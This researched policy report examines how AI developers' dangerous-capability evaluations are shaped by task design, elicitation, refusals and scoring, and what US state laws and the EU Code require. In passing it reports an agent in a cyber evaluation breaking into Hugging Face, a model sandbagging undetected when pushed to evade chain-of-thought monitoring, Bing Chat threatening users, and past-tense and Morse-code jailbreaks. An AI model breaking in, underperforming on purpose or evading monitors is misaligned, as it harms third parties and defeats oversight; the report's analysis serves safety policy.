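# What AI disclosure rules do not capture: evaluations never built, weak elicitation and tuned scenarios

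## How an AI safety result comes about, and where disclosure begins

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and several of the largest publish the results. They began doing so voluntarily. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations. A few jurisdictions have started to turn such voluntary practices into legal requirements, according to the same report. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information about evaluations and risk, or to give it to a regulator.

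A disclosure duty applies once there is a result to disclose. By then, people inside the company have decided which tests to build, how hard to push the model and how to set up each test. These choices shape what there is to disclose, but a rule that covers only disclosure does not regulate them directly.

### Capabilities, propensities and thresholds

An evaluation is a test of an AI model run to inform a safety decision. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web server. Propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do, for example whether it exploits the flaw when nobody has asked it to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both as necessary, since a dangerous ability causes harm only if it is used. It also warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability,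 a limitation that applies to everything below.

Developers use capability evaluations mainly to check a model against a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy or a law demands stronger safeguards. If the model stays under that level, the company has a below-threshold result and can usually release the model with the safeguards it already has. It reports the finding in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its evaluations and safeguards. (Some companies use the names "model card" or "model report".)

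A model rarely shows everything it can do when a tester asks once with a simple prompt. Elicitation means getting it to show its full ability, through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts, more computing power or further training. How much elicitation is enough depends on which misusers the company is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of company policies, quotes one developer's rule that testers should scale their effort to the resources of the likely misusers. A result is under-elicited when testers fall so far short of that effort that a determined user could get much more out of the model than they did.

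### One evaluation in seven steps

In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into company networks. Its system card will contain this sentence: "The model completed 9 of 50 intrusion tasks (18%), well below the 50% at which we would require stronger safeguards." The sentence is accurate, but the developer reaches it through seven steps, and a sensible person could have chosen differently at each.

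The team begins by choosing a harm to test for, here someone with no hacking experience who lets the model carry out an intrusion from start to finish. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the type of actor, the route of misuse and the AI capability of concern, because readers cannot otherwise judge whether a test fits the danger. The team could just as plausibly have chosen a professional gang that uses the model to work faster. It would then have compared people working with and without the model, and the card would give hours saved instead of tasks completed.

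The team then writes fifty tasks, each with a secret string hidden somewhere in a practice system, and a program checks whether the model returns the right string. This is inexpensive and leaves little to argue about, but it also narrows what the team measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating grading unintentionally pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. Staying unnoticed in a network for a week is hard to score by machine, so it is not among the fifty tasks. With expert judges and full-length intrusions, the team could perhaps have afforded six tasks, and the result on the card would be "1 of 6".

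The third decision is which version of the model to test. The team chooses the one it plans to release, which refuses many requests that look criminal. It declines five of the fifty tasks outright, and each refusal counts as a failure. There are good arguments both for testing this version, since it is the one the public will get, and for testing one without refusals, since users find ways around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues list reporting only safeguarded models among the practices that can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets around its safeguards. Without refusals, the invented model could have scored up to 14 of 50, or 28%.

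In the fourth step, elicitation, the team allows one attempt per task. Suppose that, of the 45 tasks the model does not refuse, it solves five every time and the other forty one time in ten. With one attempt at each, it solves 5 + 4 = 9 tasks on average, the reported 18%. If the team instead allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of solving each of the forty harder tasks rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, assuming the attempts are independent. The same model then solves around 26 of the harder tasks and 31 of 50 overall, so the team has to report 62% on the card, which is above the threshold. The ten-attempt count is the right one if an attacker can keep retrying undetected, and the single-attempt count is right if the first mistake would raise an alarm.

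At the fifth step the team sets the scenario and the scoring, and errors here can easily make the model look more dangerous than it is. The practice systems have no defender watching for intruders, and with a simulated one the score might have dropped to 4 of 50. The team also reads the transcripts and finds that in two of the nine successes the model used a solution file left in the test environment, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists as a common loophole. Whoever decides whether those two count has already seen the score.

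Scenario tuning means changing a test's setting, wording or scoring after seeing how the model responds. Much of it is ordinary repair work. In its guidance, the Network accepts that evaluators may have to reword prompts over several runs because a model refuses or misunderstands a task, but asks them to record every change and to tune on different tasks from those whose scores they report. Evaluators who tune on the reported tasks can fit their prompts to the quirks of those tasks and so overstate what the model can do on others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of models embedded in additional software, found that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent safety finding.

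The team then compares the 18% score with its threshold of 50%, which is its estimate of what a junior security professional would achieve. Had it used a complete beginner's score as the threshold, say 15%, the model would have crossed it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. The score is also imprecise with only 50 tasks. If they stand for a larger pool of possible tasks, solving 9 of them gives a 95% uncertainty range of roughly 10% to 31%. Had the threshold been 25%, it would have been more careful to call the result "inconclusive".

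Finally, an employee with a release date to meet writes one line about the result for the system card, leaving out the single attempt, the five refusals and the absence of a defender. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration. Adding the six words "under single-attempt conditions, with safeguards active" would have given readers a different impression.

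Omissions of this kind seem to be the norm. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks (standardised tests) and checked whether each was reported with a minimal set of the settings needed to rerun it. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The collection covers AI benchmarks of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence of how companies report tests of dangerous capabilities.

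### Results withheld and results that never exist

The invented card could also mislead if the team had run both versions of the test, obtained 18% and 62%, and published only the 18%. This would be selective reporting, which means withholding a result that exists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the textbook case of a research team that runs three studies and publishes the only one with a positive finding.

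Other sciences address this problem with registries, preregistration and registered reports. Researchers enter their studies in a registry, ideally before running them, so that others can notice when a result fails to appear. Preregistration, as *Reproducibility* (2025) describes it, means publicly registering predictions and experiments before conducting the experiments. For a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the design and accept the study for publication before anyone knows the results. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) traces all three in part to the complaint that null results tend to go unpublished.

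A complete AI registry, in which developers enter every safety evaluation before running it, would counter selective reporting. The evaluation that produced the withheld 62% would appear as an entry without a result, and a regulator could ask for the result.

It does much less if the team never ran the ten-attempt version. The registry would hold one entry, an accurate result of 18%, and the developer would have complied in full. The study of the professional gang would not appear, because nobody planned it. A registry can be complete only for the tests that somebody decided to run, so it does not capture upstream selection, where a result never exists or exists only in a weakened form.

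The registry would reveal more if it required more detail. An entry that had to include the full test procedure would show "one attempt per task", and an expert could discount the result. Trial runs before registration would still go unrecorded. So far the public record contains little of even this detail. Evaluation Cards is probably the closest working approximation to a registry of AI evaluations, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pilot runs and commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. Their format has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it was empty for every benchmark. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second measurement that might have revealed a weak first one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, although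 the International Network's guidance now counts it as best practice.

Registered reports do more than registries, because a reviewer can object to the single attempt while there is still time to change it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends them as a model for AI research and recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. But reviewers see only the designs that researchers submit, so they would not see the study of the gang.

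None of this requires bad faith, and the invented team had ordinary reasons for everything it did. Ten attempts use about ten times as much computing as one. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluators working under intense time pressure on commercial schedules, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. Bad faith does also occur in product testing. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

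Sometimes testers do not know what to look for. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the system's release. Even a conscientious team has no settled procedure to follow. The US standards agency NIST concedes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

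### When disclosure would be theatre

The thesis to test is that upstream selection makes the disclosure of safety evaluations mainly compliance theatre, meaning conduct that satisfies a rule on paper without changing the risk or what outsiders can know about it. This is true of a given rule only if two conditions are both met, though a rule that fails one of them may still be weak. The first is that developers build the same tests, elicit just as hard and apply the same safeguards as they would have done without the rule. The second is that someone who understands how the result came about has no better grounds after reading it than before for thinking the model safe or dangerous. The second condition concerns justified belief because a reassuring system card may well change what people believe while giving them no reason to believe it.

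The condition about beliefs can be put in numbers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of a security company, argues that a measured rate of harmful outputs never belongs to the model alone. It also depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial brings out harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the same chance if its risk is acceptable. A clean result over n independent trials then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

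[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If an evaluation runs 520 trials, with q₁ at 1 in 100 and q₀ at 1 in 200, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to about a fourteenth of what they were, which is substantial evidence of safety. If weak elicitation reduces both rates to a tenth of those values, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77. The two results would look identical in a system card that gave only the score. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the rates for the gravest harms, but they show that a clean result can carry a great deal of information or hardly any.

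They also show what disclosure can contribute. A reader who learns how the testers elicited the model can judge, at least roughly, how much the clean result is worth. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided that it gives outsiders the information they need to see the flaws. On this view, a full description of a weak test still improves what the public knows and gives a regulator something definite to ask for, such as nine more attempts. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the same group of governments as the guidance on automated tests, calls good reporting a prerequisite for meaningful oversight. This is a good argument for tests that exist, but a test that nobody built has no settings to inspect, and outsiders will notice that it is missing only if they already have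 their own idea of which tests there should be.

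## What disclosure laws and registry proposals require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and developers active in the European Union can sign a code of practice. All four texts require developers to report on their safety testing. Only the European code also contains detailed rules on how to test, so it covers upstream choices about testing that the state laws largely do not.

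California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). On these dates, SB 53 will be the only one of the three in force at the end of 2026. Congress could change that, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Pozza and colleagues mention federal efforts to replace the patchwork of state laws.

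### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

The law is about "catastrophic risk", and its definition of that term already influences the first of the seven steps, the choice of harm. The risk must be that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

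- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

In the invented example, the beginner leaves the whole intrusion to the model, so that attack could fall under the second form if the damage were large enough. The professional gang's attack probably would not, because the gang's members direct it themselves. SB 53 therefore gives the team little reason to plan the study it left out.

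A large developer must publish and comply with a framework, a written policy on managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds (the sixth step) and how it uses outside evaluators. The list does not mention elicitation, the design of tasks or the version of the model to test. If the developer makes commitments on these steps in its framework, however, it must keep them. A developer that promises ten attempts per task and then allows one has broken the law, but one attempt is probably enough if it promised only "appropriate testing".

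The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card can serve as the report. This is the seventh step, and "summaries" is vague enough that the invented card's one-line result could well qualify, without the number of attempts or the five refusals. The duty also covers only assessments made under the framework, so the report would not have to include an alarming score from an exploratory test that an engineer ran outside it.

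The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

Some risks arise before release, when a company uses a model internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. A developer that made no assessment in that period would seem to have nothing to send. But its framework must describe how it assesses internal use, so it could not easily ignore the subject altogether.

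The law's incident reports cover events outside testing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but this counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Incident reports may therefore show that an earlier reassuring test result was wrong, but they will not disclose alarming test results.

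Employees could report weak evaluations. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing safety risks if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who only thinks that the model should have been given ten attempts instead of one may not meet either condition.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

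### What New York and Illinois add

The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's SB 53 almost clause by clause, with the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same revenue limit. Unlike SB 53, it says developers must describe their frameworks "in detail". They have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment reduced these from $10 million and $30 million, so older summaries of the Act can be out of date.

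New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services and to renew it at least every two years. The items the Act lists for this registry-like filing are company names, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about evaluations.

The office's rulemaking power matters more here because it lets the office add reporting and publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could, for instance, ask for the number of attempts per task or for scores with and without safeguards, which would make weak elicitation much easier to spot. But the power covers reporting, and it is hard to read it as allowing the office to tell developers how to test.

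Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has much the same framework and transparency report requirements, and much the same penalties. It requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that claims about models are easier to verify. The duty to have a framework starts in 2028, but the Act gives no such later date for the transparency report. In 2027 a developer may therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap should matter little in practice, since California already requires a framework.

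The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Skadden describes as the first such mandate in any state. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the published documents and states whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

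The audit covers compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, but has no mandate to decide whether that framework demands enough. If the framework promises "appropriate testing", an auditor could hardly call a single attempt a deviation. But the same section also bans misleading statements, so an auditor who finds that a system card left out the five refusals could have grounds to raise the omission.

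### Whether a weak test, honestly reported, breaks the ban on false statements

All three states prohibit any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. They exempt a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose the harm in the invented example is large enough to count as catastrophic. A system card that reads "9 of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each and safeguards active" would be hard to call a violation. The test may be weak, but the statement is true and readers can see the weakness.

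The original card is harder to defend. It gives 18% and calls this "well below" the threshold without mentioning those conditions. Every word is true, but the ban also covers misleading statements. The Attorney General could argue that readers will take the sentence as a description of what the model can do, and that the omission is material because ten attempts would have produced 62%, which is above the threshold. A card that said "the model cannot help criminals break into company networks" would be even harder to defend, since no test of this kind could support that claim.

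If the team ran both versions and published only the lower score, it would struggle to show good faith, but if it never ran the ten-attempt version, it can truthfully say that it had no higher score to hide. The dispute would then be about whether the statement was reasonable, and perhaps whether a competent developer would have tried harder before making it. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of elicitation, so a court would probably have to look to industry practice, which is unsettled.

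An honestly reported weak test therefore probably does not violate the ban. The risk of a violation grows as the developer makes more confident claims based on the test. Not building a test is even less risky for the developer, because there is no statement to examine unless the card claims that the company has covered every serious cyber threat.

A developer's duty to comply with its own framework can be stricter than the ban because the good-faith exception does not apply to it, and the duty demands more of developers whose frameworks promise more. If a framework promises to match the effort of likely misusers, and those misusers could retry ten times undetected, a team that makes only one attempt may violate the duty even if it meant well and reported everything.

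### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as one way to show compliance. In its Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for the companies that sign. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

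In the first step, a signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks and develop scenarios for each risk it identifies. Cyber offence here includes both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the impact they can achieve, so it covers both the beginner and the professional gang. However, the signatory decides how many scenarios are "appropriate", so its scenarios could still cover only the beginner.

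The Code also sets duties for the second and third steps. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers need suitable expertise, enough computing power for repeat runs and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. It also requires engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the score, which would include the five refusals in the example.

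Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the scenario and the tools and software the model is likely to have in ordinary use. If the criminals in the example could retry undetected, the team would have to allow repeated attempts. A single attempt would not meet the commitment, even if the team reported it openly. How well anyone can enforce a standard like "state of the art" is a separate question.

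The Code is weaker on the fifth step. Evaluations must be valid both as measurements and as a guide to behaviour outside the test, and the glossary suggests ways to show this, such as varying the conditions, inspecting transcripts and documenting how the environment differs from the real world. The missing defender would belong in that documentation. But the Code does not explicitly require signatories to fix the scoring rule before the run or to record every change to a scenario. They must keep track of "key decisions" and show them to the EU's AI Office on request, but it is unclear whether these include the decision to count the two successes with the stray solution file.

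For the sixth step, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues list under-elicitation among the uncertainties the margin must account for, but they do not say how wide the margin should be.

The reporting duties are also much fuller than in the United States. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report with all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and explain how they elicited the model and scored the tests. They include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who read such a report would immediately see the single attempt. The public might not, because signatories publish only a summarised version, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

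Appendix 3.5 also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, with two exemptions. Under one, a signatory can go without them if it searches early but fails to find qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market already when the chapter appeared or have been through the full assessment. The signatory must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it introduces no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor increases that add no material risk) and has no known differences that would make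 it materially more dangerous.

This exemption is sensible for a minor update, but it makes an outside check depend on the developer, which selects the lightweight benchmarks and judges whether any new scenario is foreseeable. If the benchmarks miss the ability that has improved, the new model can look similar enough to avoid the external evaluation that might have found the improvement. The Code tries to limit this risk by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art benchmarks, allow a wide margin for uncertainty, and justify their use of the exemption to the AI Office.

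### Registries, reporting standards and the meaning of a "run"

None of these four texts requires a developer to register a test before running it. The Code comes closest, since a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. But a framework sets out a general policy and need not contain the design of any particular test. PREP-eval proposes preregistering AI evaluations. An entry would need to include at least the scenario, the tasks, the model version, the attempts per task, the scoring rule and the threshold to capture the example.

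STREAM applies after the test, when the developer writes its system card. It covers the threat, the model version, the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out. If a developer says it set those scores before testing, readers cannot verify the claim.

Evaluation Cards come later still, because the system collects results that are already published. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and sorted the recommendations into five groups covering design, pre-execution, execution, lifecycle and reporting. They created fields only for items likely to appear in published material, because evaluators have rarely adopted schemes that require them to fill in new forms. Software gathers benchmark descriptions, model details and settings such as the prompt template, the output limit and the temperature, which controls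 how random the answers are. Each card also records whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. The system then checks for missing settings and incomplete documentation, and checks where each result came from and whether scores are comparable.

This approach takes developers little effort, but it can record only what they have disclosed. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items in the scheme. Where a developer and an outsider reported the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat it, and the developers 0.0%. Comparing results is still useful when several organisations publish them. In 51.9% of the groups of results that came from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold.

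A registry would also have to define a "run". Suppose the invented team tries three prompts on all fifty tasks, scores 8%, 12% and 18%, and reports only the 18%. That counts as one run if a run is a published score, three if it is a configuration of the test, and 150 if it is a single attempt at a task. Evaluation Cards use one row per reported result, so the two lower scores would not appear. Under the Code, the team might have to send all three scores to the AI Office as relevant results.

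Counting configurations seems the most useful choice, since it would show the search for a better prompt without listing every attempt. The registry would still need a rule for when counting starts. If it starts when the team declares the test ready, the registry will omit all earlier trials, and readers will have no way to recover them. If it starts the first time the model is run on one of the reported tasks, the registry will include many crashes and typing errors, but readers can skip entries labelled "crashed".

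In the table, "own framework" means that the law reaches a step only if the developer's published framework contains a commitment about it.

| Step | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Law defines catastrophic risk; developer chooses what to test | Duty to assess four named risks and look for others | Developer describes it | Risk labels for benchmarks |
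| 2. Tasks | Own framework | Duty to use valid, state-of-the-art tests | Developer describes them | Benchmark description, where published |
| 3. Model version | Own framework | Access to the least safeguarded version, where appropriate | Developer describes it | Model details, where published |
| 4. Elicitation | Own framework | Duty to match relevant misusers | Developer describes it | Some settings, usually missing |
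| 5. Scenario and scoring | Own framework | Duty of validity; no explicit duty to record every change | Developer describes the scoring | Scoring measure |
| 6. Threshold | Developer publishes how it sets thresholds | Duty to set measurable levels and a safety margin | Developer says whether it fixed them in advance | Not among the four checks |
| 7. Report | Public summaries; Illinois adds audits from 2028 | Full report to the AI Office, summary for the public | Detailed system card | Record of published results |

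## Evaluations that are never built

The team in the invented example might have left out the study of the professional gang because nobody thought of the gang, nobody knew how to test for it, the study would have cost too much, building it would have produced dangerous information, or somebody preferred not to know the answer.

### Five reasons a test does not exist

Testers miss some harms because nobody has thought of them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers later found that they could get past this training by putting a request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues use this example to show that testers cannot anticipate every failure. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies' internal red teams, the people who attack a model to find its flaws, are mostly adult technical professionals and look for failures that such people can imagine.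 A company can correct this once someone points it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

For other harms, people know what they want to test but not how to test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still calls AI evaluation an immature field. One open problem is how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Developers look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform undetected, and the company concluded that it needs methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

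Cost rules out other tests. In a wet-lab trial, beginners attempt real laboratory work with or without a model's help, and the difference between the groups shows how much the model helps. In a review for the research institute Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg found no such trial among developers' biological tests, which they thought unsurprising given the expense.

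Even written tests become more expensive as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the usefulness of a test question as

φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models already know the question or have prepared for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability, so questions lose their value as models overtake them, and only a few experts can write harder ones. Whoever builds the test also captures only part of its value to society. If a test is worth $10 million to the public, costs $3 million to build and earns its builder $2 million, no company will build it for profit. Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise ever more steeply and do not prove it. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from a labour platform, micro1.

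Some tests would be dangerous to run. The most direct way to find out whether a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen would be to have someone make one, and no responsible developer would do that. Bengio and colleagues mention that even milder tests might require prompting a model to carry out tasks involved in weapons development. Testers use substitutes, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions often reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz.

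The fifth reason is that a developer may avoid a test because of the likely answer. This is the hardest reason to document, since the developer has no motive to admit it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, where an opposing lawyer could find them. Its AI example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The case shows that companies have a motive to keep quiet about problems, but not that Microsoft skipped a test.

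None of these five reasons leaves a trace in a system card, but each needs a different remedy. Outside testers could think of harms the developer missed, research could produce missing methods, public money could fund expensive tests, and a secure facility could house dangerous ones. A developer that avoids a test because it fears the result would probably have to be compelled to run it. A regulator could require developers to list the tests they considered and rejected, with reasons. This would help when the obstacle is method, cost or danger, but the list could not include a harm that nobody had considered, and a company that feared the result could write "too expensive", which would often be partly true.

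A real case shows how hard it is to tell why a developer did not build an evaluation. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. The company writes that the incident "brought to light" vulnerabilities, which suggests that nobody had noticed them. But an outsider cannot rule out that someone had noticed them and lacked the time or money to build a test.

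A missing test is not evidence of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about evaluation gaps in general: they create uncertainty, but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. If the capability does exist, though, a gap can badly distort the overall estimate of risk. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on one scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, and the model's true level is y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than x is

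exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

Suppose the true level is 8, the threshold for stronger safeguards is 7, and r is 1 everywhere. The tests have a 63% chance of detecting that the AI system is over the threshold, and the estimate is about 1 too low on average. If nobody has built tests for levels between 6 and 8, r is 0 there, so the tests can never detect that the system is over the threshold, and the average estimate is about 3 too low. Bova and colleagues' mathematical model leaves out false alarms, which real tests produce, so its estimate can never be too high.

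### What gets studied, and by whom

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample of AI risks because some are systematically left untested, so a government that waits for evidence before regulating will neglect those risks. They are responding to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. One such call came from California's governor, who said when he vetoed the earlier bill SB 1047 that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

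Evaluations are skewed partly because some harms are easier to study than others. Researchers can readily check whether a model makes hostile statements about a demographic group, and developers can train it not to, but the same models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. Benchmarks have to be simple and standardised, which makes them poor guides to real-world effects. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. Harms without precedent leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

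The people who do the research also influence what they find. Most of them work in a few countries, and fairness research that grew out of Western debates on race and gender can overlook caste in India. Casper and colleagues also cite a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. Those papers mentioned values related to performance far more often than user rights and ethical principles. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

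These facts make gaps likely, which is a reason to look for them, but they do not show that any particular test is missing as a result.

Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules on procedure and documentation, because these produce the missing evidence. They respond to the complaint that such rules are a burden by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on the paper's list, such as risk assessments.

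Under one of their 15 proposals, courts could compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors, which would make it legally risky to skip a test that everyone else ran. None of the seven jurisdictions in their survey had such a rule in February 2025. The comparison also would not help with a test that the whole industry had left out.

### Biological tests at eight developers

Biological weapons are a good place to look for gaps because the EU Code and the three state laws all name them. In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had reported about their biological tests. Anthropic had run ten on Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI four on o3 and o4-mini. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave hardly any details. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had run any such tests. xAI had written in a draft policy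 that it had "examined utilizing" four tests, without saying whether it had used them.

Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench (general biological research) and the Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses). Models scored so high on the first two that those tests could hardly distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. The best model scored 43.8% on the virology test, about twice the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on questions from their own specialities.

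No developer had tested the hands-on skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, and the tests barely covered whether an attacker could get access to a suitable laboratory. Only Anthropic reported an uplift trial on a current model, which compared people with and without the model's help, and the participants worked with text, not in a laboratory. The trial's description was also puzzling, because participants without the model scored 25% and the level for serious concern was five times the baseline, which would seem to require a score of 125%.

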